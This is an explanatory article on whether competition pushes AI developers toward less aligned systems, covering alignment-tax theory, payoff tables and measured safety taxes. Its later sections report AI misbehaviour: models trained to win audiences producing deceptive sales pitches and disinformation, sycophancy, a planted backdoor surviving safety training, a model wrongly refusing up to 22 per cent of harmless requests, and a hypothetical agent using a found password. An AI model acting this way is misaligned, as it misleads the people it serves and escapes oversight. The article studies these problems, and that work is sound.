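# The alignment–capability tradeoff under competition: does competitive pressure push AI developers toward less aligned systems?

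## What is the argument that competition makes AI less aligned?

The alignment–capability tradeoff is the idea that developers of artificial intelligence (AI) cannot make a system follow people's wishes more faithfully without giving up time, money, or some of what the system can do. If this is right, a company that accepts the loss releases a slower or more expensive product than a rival that does not, and customers and investors move to the rival. The most widely used systems would then be the less faithful ones, even if nobody in the industry wanted that. Researchers disagree about nearly every step of this argument, and some hold that AI systems able to make agreements with one another could reverse the competitive pressure.

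### Alignment, capability and the alignment tax

AI researcher Andrew Critch gives the example of a company that hands its day-to-day management to an AI system. Every few days the system presents its plans to the board of directors, who correct what they dislike. These meetings keep the company close to what the directors want, but they take time, and a rival whose automated manager rarely consults its board closes deals faster. So the directors tell their system to consult them less, even if it warns them that its decisions will then fit their wishes less well. Critch adds that every board in this position would like all the other boards to stop doing this.

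The directors are the system's principals, the people or organisation it acts for. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its principals want. Capability is how well it performs the tasks people build, buy or deploy it to do. For the automated manager, that means running a company quickly and at a profit.

Paul Christiano, who led language-model alignment work at OpenAI before moving to the Alignment Research Center, defined a narrower notion, intent alignment, in an interview with Filan (2021). A system is intent aligned if it is trying to do what its user wants. Critch, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), separates this from impact alignment, where the system succeeds in doing what the user wants. The difference matters in the boardroom because a manager that sincerely tries to serve its directors can still drift from their wishes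 if it seldom hears from them.

Small shortfalls in alignment also add up, which is one reason to treat alignment as a matter of degree. Critch gives the example of an operation that AI systems carry out a million times. To be just 55 per cent sure that all million go safely, one has to be about 99.99994 per cent sure of each. A loss of alignment too slight for any single customer to notice could therefore matter a good deal across an economy.

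Single-single alignment is the alignment of one AI system with one principal, leaving aside how systems with different principals interact. The term comes from a scheme in Critch and David Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which classifies cases by the number of humans and the number of AI systems involved. An institution counts as one human if it is united enough to act like one. Much of the technical research on catastrophic risk had focused on the one-to-one case. Critch and Krueger doubted that the case would stay one-to-one for long, and if they are right, competition will soon follow technical success. Once somebody can delegate effectively to a powerful system, outsiders will want a share of control over it, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators can also make money by selling copies, and other groups that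 have seen what the system can do will try to build their own.

An alignment tax is the performance, money or time a developer gives up by building an aligned system instead of the best less aligned alternative. *Alignment Tax*, a glossary entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes two extremes. With no tax, alignment doesn't reduce performance, so there is no reason to deploy an unaligned system. With the maximum tax, alignment destroys all performance, so the choice is between an unaligned system and no benefit from AI at all. According to the entry, the tax is probably somewhere in between. It could also be negative if aligning a system made it more useful.

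Some alignment taxes take time or money without making the product weaker. Six extra months of safety work, for example, may leave the finished system just as capable as it would have been. But if a competitor releases a better system during those months, the careful developer's system will be behind when it launches. Under competition, a tax in time or money therefore tends to become a tax in relative performance.

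### The argument in five steps

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (March 2021) presents stories in which companies automate to keep up with one another until humans no longer control the economy. A "robust agent-agnostic process" is one that continues regardless of who carries out each step, as a group walking to a restaurant keeps going when one member wanders off. Critch regards competitive pressure as such a process, so he concludes that aligning or shutting down a single system or company may not be enough to stop it.

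Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, wrote the five steps in a comment on the post to summarize Critch's argument as she understood it. They mix quite different kinds of claims.

1. Any solution to single-single alignment involves a tradeoff between alignment and capability. This is an empirical claim, at least for existing methods: researchers can compare a system before and after alignment training. The word "any" reaches further than such tests can, since it covers methods that nobody has yet invented.
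2. If developers do not design their systems to be cooperative, each system in a competitive environment either goes out of business or slides toward the capability end of the tradeoff, and catastrophe results. The slide is a strategic claim, about the best reply to what rivals do. That it continues as far as catastrophe, when it might stop at shoddy products and a few scandals, is conjecture.
3. If developers do design their systems to be cooperative, the systems will strike deals that keep them toward the alignment end. This is a conjecture about how future systems would behave. It has a strategic condition inside it, because a deal of this sort holds only if the parties can detect or deter cheating.
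4. Once the technical knowledge exists, incentives favour cooperative systems, because mutually beneficial deals put them ahead even on capability alone. Producing that knowledge therefore prevents the catastrophe. The reasoning is strategic, but it depends on a quantity, the size of the gains from deals, that is so far a matter of conjecture.
5. Some developers may irrationally deploy uncooperative systems all the same, and regulation may have to stop them. Such regulation is fairly easy to promote, because an uncooperative system has little edge and mostly threatens to drag everyone into a mutually destructive contest. This is a political conjecture, and it leans heavily on the claim that deals pay. If uncooperative systems kept a real advantage, regulators would face companies with a great deal of money at stake.

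One can accept the pessimistic first part of this argument without accepting the optimistic rest. An aligned system that makes deals outperforms a less aligned system that makes none if its gain from those deals is larger than the alignment tax. But a system doesn't have to be aligned to cooperate, so a less aligned system that bargains well could get the same gain without the tax. Deals therefore protect alignment only if the parties make staying aligned a condition of the deal and have some way to check that it is met.

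Kosoy thought the argument had merit. She mainly doubted whether people need to design cooperation in advance, because they could delegate this to AI systems already aligned with them.

### Two developers and one choice

A small table shows why competitors might build less aligned systems even though they all dislike the outcome. Two developers, A and B, each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to be careful and accept the alignment tax or be careless and avoid it. The numbers are illustrative and represent whatever the developers value, chiefly profit.

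| | B is careful | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 3, B gets 10 |
| A is careless | A gets 10, B gets 3 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

If B is careful, A earns 8 by being careful and 10 by being careless. If B is careless, A earns 3 by being careful and 4 by being careless. A therefore does better by being careless whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both choose carelessness and each earns 4, when each would have earned 8 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

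The developers in the example don't have to be reckless. Even a developer that sincerely regrets the outcome loses a point by being careful alone. Critch's post describes a race to the bottom on safety standards, in which a company that tries to keep its standards falls behind. Critch also notes that races to the top and to the middle have historical precedents, and that competition is likely to work differently across industries, so the payoffs above are one possibility among several.

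The example's most basic assumption is that a developer can gain by being careless. The payoff of 10 requires both an alignment tax and customers who do not punish a developer for avoiding it. The example also assumes that the developers choose only once. Real companies release one model after another, and A may be less willing to gain 2 points today if B would respond by being careless from then on, because A would then lose 4 points in every later round.

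The developers also cannot make a binding agreement. If they could, and the agreement took 3 points from any developer who was careless, the dilemma would disappear, because care would be each developer's best choice whatever the other did. Against a careful rival, A would get 8 points for being careful and 7 for being careless. Against a careless rival, A would get 3 points for being careful and 1 for being careless.

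Finally, the losses from carelessness are shared. Suppose that carelessness by one or both developers exposes each to an expected loss of 3 points from an accident. A lone careless developer then gets 7 and its careful rival 0, and two careless developers get 1 each. A developer now does better by being careful if its rival is careful (8 points instead of 7), but still does better by being careless if its rival is careless (1 instead of 0). A shared danger of this size therefore does not remove the problem, although a private penalty of the same size would. Both developers can stay careful if they trust each other, but without that trust both will cut corners even though they know the risk.

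Whatever numbers go into it, the table covers only the claims that alignment requires developers to give something up and that competition moves them toward less aligned systems. The developers are its only decision-makers, and it leaves out AI systems that could bargain on their behalf.

### Paying the tax or reducing it

*Alignment tax*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, credits Christiano with distinguishing two ways to respond to an alignment tax. One is to get developers to bear it, either by persuading individual actors or by helping groups coordinate. The other is to reduce it, either by advancing existing algorithms that are easier to align or by making other existing algorithms easier to align.

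In the two-developer example, persuasion means finding a developer willing to take 3 when it could have 4, and coordination means getting both to settle on 8. Neither changes how much a developer gains by being careless. Reducing the alignment tax shrinks that gain, which is 2 points against a careful rival and 1 point against a careless one. Once both gains are gone, developers have no incentive to be careless. Reducing the tax is therefore attractive where persuasion looks hopeless, because it doesn't depend on goodwill.

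Kosoy pointed out that aligned systems may have to compete with unaligned ones already in use, in which case safety must not reduce capability at all. She suspected that this requirement is impossible to meet in its strictest form, and that aligned systems would need a significant head start. A small loss of capability is still much easier to bear than a large one, and a developer with a comfortable lead can accept it for a while.

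Critch granted that a lower alignment tax would make companies less tempted to trade alignment for capability. But he thought one more good researcher would reduce the risk more by working on bargaining and mutual governance among companies and countries, because large technology firms already have strong reasons to make their systems do what the firms want. Christiano answered that few people were yet working on alignment, that early work could make a large difference, and that commercial incentives might not make systems aligned enough to be safe. Neither denies that the tax matters, but they disagree about where more effort would do the most good.

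### What "less aligned" can mean

People who say that competition makes AI less aligned may mean any of three things. A developer may assign fewer staff and less computing power to safety, and do less testing. It may release a system earlier than it otherwise would. Or the system itself may be more inclined to act against the wishes of the people it acts for, for instance when nobody is checking.

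Reduced safety effort and less aligned systems often go together, but they need not. A company could halve its safety budget and ship an equally well-behaved system if the work it cut was achieving little, or spend heavily on methods that fail. Releasing a system early leaves the developer and the public knowing less about its dispositions, and leaves less time to find and fix faults, but it doesn't change the dispositions the system has at that point. Evidence that competitors rush each other therefore doesn't show that their systems behave worse unless we also know how much the lost money or time would have improved them.

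The payoff table concerns spending and timing, which developers choose directly, while the slide toward the capability end in Kosoy's summary concerns the systems themselves. Critch's automated manager doesn't fit neatly into either category, and he and Christiano disagreed about it. Critch considers the manager highly aligned, though it loses a little alignment with each meeting that its board gives up. Christiano replied that a system that keeps its directors content from day to day while moving further from what they really want is a standard example of misalignment. Another participant suggested that they might be picturing different meetings. If a small team could correct the manager in a couple of days, it is only slightly misaligned. If the correction would take a significant share of the human effort that went into training the system, the manager was already badly misaligned, and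 competition only removed the supervision that had kept this in check.

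## Does making an AI system more aligned make it less capable?

The first claim in Kosoy's summary is that any solution to single-single alignment requires giving up some capability. A short logical argument seems to prove this. The argument is sound, but we can learn little about real developers from it. Researchers have also tried to measure the loss in language models. Their results range from severe losses to small gains, and the training method seems to account for much of the difference.

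### The best system in a smaller set

Consider every system that a developer could build with a given budget by a given date, and pick out those that meet some standard of alignment. The best system in this smaller group also belongs to the larger group, so it can't be more capable than the best system there. If S is the full set, A the aligned part of it, and c(s) the capability of a system s, then

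max c(s) over A ≤ max c(s) over S.

The difference between the two sides is an idealised alignment tax. It is never negative, and it never shrinks as the standard gets stricter, because a stricter standard removes systems from A.

But the inequality doesn't determine how large the tax is. The tax is zero if the most capable system meets the standard, and a tax of one part in a million would also satisfy the inequality.

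No developer finds the most capable system in S. Developers start from a model they already have, try some changes and keep what works. Suppose the best possible system would score 100 on some test, the best aligned one would score 95, and a company's current model scores 60. If alignment training lifts that model to 70, the idealised tax is still 5 points, but the company has gained 10. Its rivals are also far from the maximum, so the market effect of alignment work depends on how it changes the models people have actually built.

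The argument also assumes that one can measure capability without measuring alignment. A language model that has only been pretrained, meaning trained only to predict text, often continues a request instead of carrying it out. If a customer pastes in a broken program and asks for a repair, the model might write a second customer's complaint about the same bug. An expert could perhaps get it to produce the repair. But if capability means performance on the tasks for which people buy a system, then it includes doing what the customer asked, and training that improves this makes the model more capable.

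The argument is stronger where competition has gone on for a long time. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, observed that at least one unaligned system will gain an advantage by acting unethically in ways that aligned systems won't. He thought the advantage might well be small, in which case it would matter only under extremely intense competition on cost and performance. But given enough time, many designs appear, and minor differences between them can outweigh luck. The premise could therefore hold for a mature industry that has tried nearly everything, even if it is wrong about developers now.

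### Three taxes and three ways to compete

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, divides the burden of aligning a model into three kinds. A performance tax is a drop in what the model can do compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax covers researchers' time, computing, and pay for the people who rate answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one.

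Leike also proposed a way to measure the performance tax. If the aligned model needs T per cent more computing at inference (while it is answering) to match the baseline's score, the tax is T per cent. A developer that always has to generate two answers and keep the better one uses twice the computing, so the tax is 100 per cent. Leike puts the tax at 40 per cent for a model that needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks. Counting only the extra answers, as in the first example, gives 30 per cent, because ten tasks take 13 answers instead of 10.

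This conversion works only if somebody can tell which answer is better and the model still gets the task right some of the time. Extra attempts won't bring back a skill the model has lost entirely.

Leike's figures for the other two taxes come from OpenAI's early language models. He guessed that developing InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, cost about 5 to 20 per cent of what GPT-3 itself had cost to develop. Most of that effort would have been the same for a model ten times larger or smaller. Alignment training took about nine months for GPT-3 and later about three, because the team could reuse data and code. Leike warned against extrapolating from this speed-up, because developers will need different methods once models do work that people struggle to judge, and practice with the old methods may not save them much time.

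Kokotajlo classifies the disadvantages of alignment by how they affect a system's ability to compete. A system is performance-competitive to the extent that it does the relevant tasks as well as rival systems, cost-competitive to the extent that it is no more expensive to build and run, and date-competitive to the extent that its developers can create it by the time rival systems exist, or not much later.

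An invented example shows how the two schemes fit together. A company has spent $100 million on a coding assistant that solves 80 of 100 test jobs, using $1 of computing per job. It then trains the assistant to leave alone any files unrelated to the job, which costs another $10 million and takes three months. The new version solves 74 jobs at the first attempt. If it makes two attempts at every job and uses the customer's tests to choose between them, it solves 80 again.

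| What the company gives up | Leike's name for it | Effect in Kokotajlo's terms |
|---|---|---|
| 6 jobs in 100, or $1 more computing per job | Performance tax of 100 per cent | Less performance-competitive with one attempt, less cost-competitive with two |
| $10 million | Development tax of 10 per cent | Slightly less cost-competitive |
| Three months | Time-to-deployment tax | Less date-competitive |

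The company can therefore accept a higher running cost instead of a loss of performance, and it will pick whichever its customers mind less. If sales are large, the $10 million hardly matters, since it adds 10 cents to each of 100 million jobs, but the company can't recover the three months.

How much each loss matters depends on the kind of competition. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a single project's system starts improving itself very rapidly, which gives the project a decisive advantage. A rival project loses if its system takes 100 days longer to build, even if that system is twice as capable at half the price. The coding company's three-month delay would be almost as damaging. In another scenario, AI systems take over the economy gradually across several decades, so a three-month delay doesn't matter, but doubling the running cost is a serious handicap. In a third, powerful factions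 spend almost a decade outmanoeuvring one another, and the quality of their AI advisers matters far more than the price, so any of them would pay $2 for the better answer.

Kokotajlo sorted alignment methods in the same way, though he called these remarks "mere hot takes". He expected that training state-of-the-art systems to have human values would sacrifice little performance but take a long time to get right. He thought training systems to imitate people and then scaling them up would be quicker but less competitive on cost and performance.

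Some uses of AI could remain practical despite a very large alignment tax. Leike's example is AI systems that do alignment research, since these don't have to compete for customers. If the research for each new generation of models would cost 1 per cent of that generation's development budget before any tax, a 1,000 per cent tax would make it eleven times as expensive, or 11 per cent of the budget. Delay would matter more, because if alignment research falls behind capability, people have to agree to slow down or pause, which is hard.

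### Early measurements

The early evidence comes mostly from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training steers the model toward the answers they prefer. When OpenAI trained the first version of InstructGPT this way, the model's scores fell on some standard tests of question answering and translation. Mixing pretraining data back into the training removed most, but not all, of the loss.

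That remedy suggests that the model had been forgetting, which Lin and colleagues studied directly. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports their finding that RLHF lowered performance in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Of the remedies Lin and colleagues compared, merging models, for example by averaging a model's weights from before and after the training, gave the best compromise, though a slight loss remained.

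Other early studies found that the tax depended on model size, including two reviewed in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026). Askell and colleagues (2021) used a prompt to make models behave as helpful, honest assistants. Large models lost little performance, though on one test of word prediction the loss was about the same at every size. Bai and colleagues (2022) found that RLHF reduced the scores of models below about 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. It raised the scores of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters, at least on tests that gave them no worked examples first.

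These results gave reason to hope that the alignment tax would disappear as models grew. But each result came from a few sizes of one model family, and none of those models had the long reasoning training that developers introduced later.

### The safety tax in reasoning models

A large reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied such models through two stages of training. Reasoning training made them better at solving problems but also more willing to help with harmful requests. Safety training then partly reversed both changes. The models gave fewer harmful answers, but their accuracy fell on three reasoning benchmarks. The researchers called this loss of accuracy the safety tax.

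Huang and colleagues compared two sets of safety examples. DirectRefusal pairs harmful requests with very short reasoning and a refusal, while SafeChain contains long reasoning written by a DeepSeek model. DirectRefusal restored more safety but also reduced accuracy more. They concluded that safety and reasoning are hard to reconcile in this training sequence, which is a much narrower claim than the first step of Kosoy's summary.

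Several groups have since tried to reduce the loss of capability. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Xie, Huang and colleagues suspected that the loss came from training a model to imitate text unlike its own. They had the model restate each safety example in its own words, discarded restatements that rambled or commented on the instructions, and trained the model on the rest.

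*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) replaced imitation with reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own answers and another model scores them. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also used reinforcement learning and added a rule for cases where safety and reasoning conflict.

The table gives some of their results. Higher numbers are better, but the studies used different tests, so numbers can be compared only within a row.

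| Study | Model and training | Safety, before and after | Capability, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B, DirectRefusal as written | 38.3 → 99.5 | 57.8 → 18.5 (four reasoning tests) |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B, DirectRefusal restated by the model | 38.3 → 96.3 | 57.8 → 48.7 (same tests) |
| Jia and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, imitation of SafeChain | 0.37 → 0.37 | 46.30 → 42.60 (AIME24, competition mathematics) |
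| Jia and colleagues | Same model, reinforcement learning | 0.37 → 0.78 | 46.30 → 49.53 (AIME24) |
| Jia and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning | 0.73 → 0.81 | 74.22 → 75.16 (AIME24) |
| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.03 → 92.80 | 65.50 → 64.82 (mathematics, code and knowledge) |
| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 65.80 → 94.28 | 73.35 → 73.84 (same tests) |
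| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion parameters | 94.63 → 98.80 | 86.63 → 85.29 (MMLU, general knowledge) |

The first row shows a severe loss of capability, with the model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, dropping from 81.4 to 10.2 per cent. Restating the examples recovered about three quarters of the average loss, but left the model 9 points below where it started and slightly less safe than training on the original examples had. With STAR-1, a more carefully filtered set of examples, the loss without restating was smaller (57.8 to 40.7), and restating recovered only 3.4 points. Xie and colleagues also found that reasoning fell further the more the training text differed from the model's own, which supports their explanation. These results all come from one 7-billion-parameter model, and the researchers capped each answer at 5,000 tokens (pieces of words),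 which can lower the score of a model that reasons at length.

Jia and colleagues have the strongest evidence that there is no alignment tax. Their 7-billion-parameter model improved on two safety tests and four reasoning tests. The reasoning gains are small, however. AIME24 has thirty questions, so the 3.2-point gain is about one question. Qwen3-8B's accuracy in graduate-level science fell from 59.53 to 58.33 per cent. Imitation sometimes worked well too. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on STAR-1 brought its safety score to 0.76 and slightly raised its AIME24 score. Training on SafeChain lowered accuracy without improving safety, so a developer that measured the tax with SafeChain alone would have concluded that alignment wasn't worth the money.

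Sun and colleagues claim to have effectively eliminated the safety tax. At each step of training, their method works out a direction in which to adjust the model's weights for safety, s, and another for reasoning, r. If the two conflict, so that s·r is negative, it replaces s with

s − (s·r / r·r) r,

which is at right angles to r. To a first approximation, the safety adjustment then does reasoning no harm. What remains is a second-order loss, and Sun and colleagues prove an upper limit on it that depends on the squares of the step sizes. The proof concerns the kinds of reasoning task in the training mix, and says nothing about skills outside it.

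Their own results show a tax slightly above zero. The 7-billion-parameter model lost 0.7 points on average and 6 points on one coding test, and the largest model lost 1.3 points on MMLU. The comparison may understate the tax, because their training also included extra mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks that the "before" models never received. A rival that put the same effort into reasoning alone might have ended up ahead. Development also took extra compute, with the largest model trained for 500 steps on 1,024 specialised chips.

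Users would probably notice the increase in wrongly refused requests before the loss of reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter model wrongly refused 4.67 per cent of harmless requests before the training and 22.33 per cent afterwards. Without harmless examples in the training mix, the figure was 47.67 per cent. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) calls this wider loss of usefulness on harmless requests the safety cost, which was substantial for this model, and uses safety tax only for the loss of reasoning.

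Training a model for capability may undo its alignment, depending on the training method. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training in mathematics or code. When the models learned by imitating worked solutions, the share of harmful answers rose by about 25 percentage points. When they learned from rewards for answers that a program could check, the share fell by about 3 points. That fall is an average, and one 32-billion-parameter model went from 9.9 to 15.7 per cent harmful answers on the largest set of requests. These results don't show whether alignment reduces capability. But if capability training makes a model less safe, the developer has to pay for safety training again after every upgrade.

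Taken together, the experiments give good reason to think that much of the safety tax reported in 2025 came from crude training methods.

### What the tests leave out

Most of these experiments used open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and nearly all measured safety by whether a model refused harmful requests or produced harmful text. Safety in this sense is only a small part of doing what a principal wants, especially for agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves).

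*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) separates three questions: whether the agent did the task, whether it stayed within the authority it was given, and whether it resisted an adversary's attempts to take control. A score for refusing or complying mixes up the first and third questions and leaves out the second. The paper also argues that extra safety training can make an agent less safe than the model it started from, so a developer can incur an alignment tax and still end up with a less aligned system.

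Staying within authorised limits could make an AI system less capable. An agent that stops when it lacks permission will finish fewer jobs than one that uses a password it happens to find. Honesty could also reduce what a system achieves, for instance when a sales assistant admits that the customer doesn't need the product. Developers who insist on reasoning that people can read may have to give up faster or more compact ways for a model to think. Check-ins with a person take up that person's time, which extra computing can't replace. These losses are plausible, but a test of mathematics or general knowledge wouldn't measure any of them.

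Canale provides some evidence about honesty, but it concerns effort rather than lost capability. Canale models the effort needed to reach a fixed safety target as a·N^α, where N is model size and a is a constant. If the exponent α is below 1, effort grows more slowly than model size. In a pilot on models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, Canale estimated an exponent of −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.89 for correcting sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user regardless of the facts. By these estimates, a model ten times larger would need about 0.9 times the effort to correct false answers and 7.8 times as much to correct sycophancy.

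The estimate for sycophancy is too uncertain to show whether the true exponent is below 1. For false answers, the exponent rose toward 1 among the larger models, so extrapolating is risky. The pilot also used a light form of fine-tuning and questions with two possible answers.

Canale's pilot also included a backdoor, an unwanted behavior planted in the model that appears only in response to a particular trigger. When the trigger was known, 128 to 256 training examples were enough to remove the backdoor, but when it was unknown, the backdoor survived safety training at four of the five model sizes. Getting a model to pass a safety test can therefore take much less effort than removing the fault the test was meant to find.

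The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that studies of the alignment tax measure different aspects of the tradeoff. It recommends measuring safety, people's preferences and usefulness together instead of assuming that a loss is unavoidable. For agents, it would also make sense to measure authorised scope and the time spent waiting for people.

### Could the tax be negative?

Some researchers think the right techniques would make systems more capable by making them more aligned. RLHF is their main example. Leike reports that, on prompts from OpenAI's public testing site, people on average preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, even though GPT-3 had examples to guide it. The smaller model did better because it had been trained to be helpful. The gains that Bai and colleagues found in larger models also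 support this view.

If this held generally, it would remove the two-developer dilemma. Supporters hope to find other techniques with the same property, perhaps by building systems that are better to work with because they take other people's interests into account, but this remains speculative.

One objection is that comparing RLHF models with raw pretrained models understates the alignment tax. RLHF rewards helpful answers and can also penalise harmful ones, and the rewards for helpfulness may account for all of the gain. A developer could keep those rewards without training the model to refuse harmful requests. Leike notes that the preference for InstructGPT doesn't account for content restrictions, which may carry a tax of their own. So the tax can be negative compared with a raw pretrained model but positive compared with a model trained only to please its user, which is what a careless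 rival would sell.

Even when a technique's capability gains can't be separated from its alignment benefits, people who care about safety may achieve little by promoting it, because companies will adopt it for profit anyway. The better products also attract money and bring the next generation of models sooner, which leaves less time to work on the alignment problems that the technique doesn't solve.

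Defenders answer that companies will pursue capability anyway, so the gains had better come from methods that also improve alignment. This argument is persuasive if the technique replaces other ways of gaining capability. If developers add it to their other methods, the argument depends on whether the extra alignment is worth more than the lost time, which can't be determined from benchmark scores.

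Some alignment training can also make a model more capable (a negative alignment tax) even if further training makes it less capable (a positive one). Suppose a company can do no alignment training, a moderate amount or a great deal, and its model would then score 50, 80 or 74 on the tasks its customers care about. Even the most thorough training gives a better score than none. But competent rivals will sell the model that scores 80, not the one that scores 50, so the company has a commercial reason to stop at the moderate amount, however much the additional alignment would benefit everyone else.

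## Do customers reward aligned systems or misaligned ones?

If a company does only as much alignment training as satisfies its customers most, those customers decide how aligned its systems are. They will set a high standard for faults that they notice and that harm them. But they have little reason to object to faults that please them or harm other people, and they may even prefer a product that has them.

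### Visible and hidden faults

A fault is visible if the buyer can detect it in time to choose another product, and hidden otherwise. Unreliable code is often visible, because the program crashes and the buyer's staff have to repair it. Flattery is harder to notice because it feels like good service. A shop may know that its AI sales agent deceives people, but the shoppers bear the loss. A rare catastrophic failure stays hidden until it happens, and much of the damage may fall on people who never bought the system.

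The table gives invented figures for these four cases. Each fault does $100 of harm on average, and the last column is the loss the buyer foresees from the fault minus any gain the buyer gets from it.

| Fault | Loss that falls on the buyer | Loss the buyer foresees | Buyer's gain from the fault | Most the buyer would pay to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable code | $90 | $72 | $0 | $72 |
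| Flattery | $50 | $10 | $15 | −$5 |
| Deceiving shoppers | $10 | $5 | $20 | −$15 |
| Rare catastrophic failure | $20 | $2 | $0 | $2 |

If an aligned version costs $10 more, only people who want reliable code will buy it. If the amount a buyer would pay to remove a fault is negative, the buyer would pay to keep the fault.

Customers give rare failures so little weight because they seldom see them. Suppose a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $50 million accident at each customer. The average loss is then $5,000 per customer per year. With 1,000 customers, about nine years in ten pass without an accident, and in those years the dangerous product looks as good as a safe one. Even a customer that knows the odds may have only $1 million to lose before going bankrupt, so its own average loss is $100 a year. A developer might withhold such a system for fear of lawsuits or regulators,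 but customers are unlikely to ask it to.

The same product can have some faults that customers notice and others that they don't. A coding assistant soon loses customers if the programs it writes crash, but it may keep them for years if the programs run smoothly and contain a security hole.

### Training a model to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested the effects of training language models to please an audience that can't check what it reads. Two open models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. El and Zou instructed the models to stay true to the source material.

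Another model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated an audience of 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two messages about the same item, wrote down its thoughts and chose one message. El and Zou then trained the models in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate the message that most characters preferred and the reasoning behind it. Text feedback does the same and also trains the model to predict the characters' thoughts. The competing messages in training were drafts from the same model rather than messages from rival companies.

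El and Zou measured harm by having GPT-4o check every test message for particular faults. In their best-known results, a 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing, a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, and a 7.5 per cent rise in engagement with 188.6 per cent more disinformation.

The gains and harms are in different units. The gains are percentage points above an even split, so "6.3 per cent" means the trained model's pitch beat the untrained model's in about 56 of every 100 contests, not that a shop sold 6.3 per cent more goods. The harms are relative increases, mostly from a low base.

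| Task and fault | Gain, in points above 50 | Relative rise in the fault | Messages with the fault, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: deceptive marketing | 6.3 (Llama, rejection fine-tuning) | 14.0% (Llama, text feedback) | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections: disinformation | 4.9 (Llama, text feedback) | 22.3% (Qwen, rejection fine-tuning) | 5.70% → 6.97% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 4.9 (Llama, text feedback) | 12.5% (Qwen, rejection fine-tuning) | 26.69% → 30.01% |
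| Social media: disinformation | 7.5 (Qwen, text feedback) | 188.6% (Qwen, text feedback) | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe acts | 7.5 (Qwen, text feedback) | 16.3% (Qwen, text feedback) | 1.60% → 1.86% |

Only the social media pairs take the gain and the harm from the same trained model. The Llama model that gained 6.3 points in sales produced 5.7 per cent more deceptive pitches, not 14.0 per cent. In elections, the Llama model that gained 4.9 points produced 26.2 per cent more disinformation and 8.5 per cent more populist rhetoric, so correcting the election pairs raises the disinformation figure and lowers the populism figure.

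The sales result is also fragile, because the whole 14 per cent increase comes from one of the three runs of the GPT-4o check that El and Zou averaged. In the other two, GPT-4o flagged exactly the same share of Llama's pitches, 2.54 per cent, before and after training with text feedback. The rise in social media disinformation is much firmer. It went from about 17 posts in 1,024 before training to 49 after, and all three runs gave similar results.

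Misleading people can't explain most of the trained models' gains. Llama's share of deceptive pitches rose by about 0.3 points after text feedback. An untrained model wins half its contests against itself, so even if every extra deceptive pitch had won, the model would have gained only about 0.16 points, but it gained 5.9. For Qwen's social media posts, the same calculation attributes at most 1.6 of the 7.5 points gained to deception. Most of the gain came from messages that GPT-4o did not flag, although some of them may have exaggerated in ways that the check missed. One pitch praised the "high-quality materials" of a watch case whose description never mentioned them, which El and Zou treat as a grey area. Another said the case was silicone, which the model had made up.

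The disinformation check was also narrow. It flagged any number or quantitative claim absent from the source, so it would catch a post that gave 80 deaths where the article had at least 78, but would miss a false story without figures. By this measure, training with text feedback reduced the share of Llama's social media posts containing disinformation from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent, even as the posts won more approval. El and Zou nonetheless found that the fault became more common in nine of their ten combinations of model and fault.

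A repeat of the experiment used an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. The gains were as large or larger, but the harms were less consistent. On average, populist rhetoric rose by 19.3 per cent and deceptive marketing by 18.0 per cent, while disinformation in campaign statements did not change and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by 5.7 per cent. With text feedback, Qwen gained 7.75 points in sales, while the share of its pitches that were deceptive rose by only 6 per cent from a base of 1.17 per cent.

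El and Zou also tested one of the Llama sales models on people. Thirty-eight participants compared pitches for 49 products and preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2 per cent). This is good evidence that the persuasive style works on people, but it doesn't show that they reward deception, because no participant bought a product and found out what it was made of. The simulated shoppers couldn't return goods or write reviews either, so every fault in the experiment was hidden. El and Zou accept that real users could draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented claims. According to the commentary *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment*, using a few simulated characters to represent a large human audience is a significant limitation.

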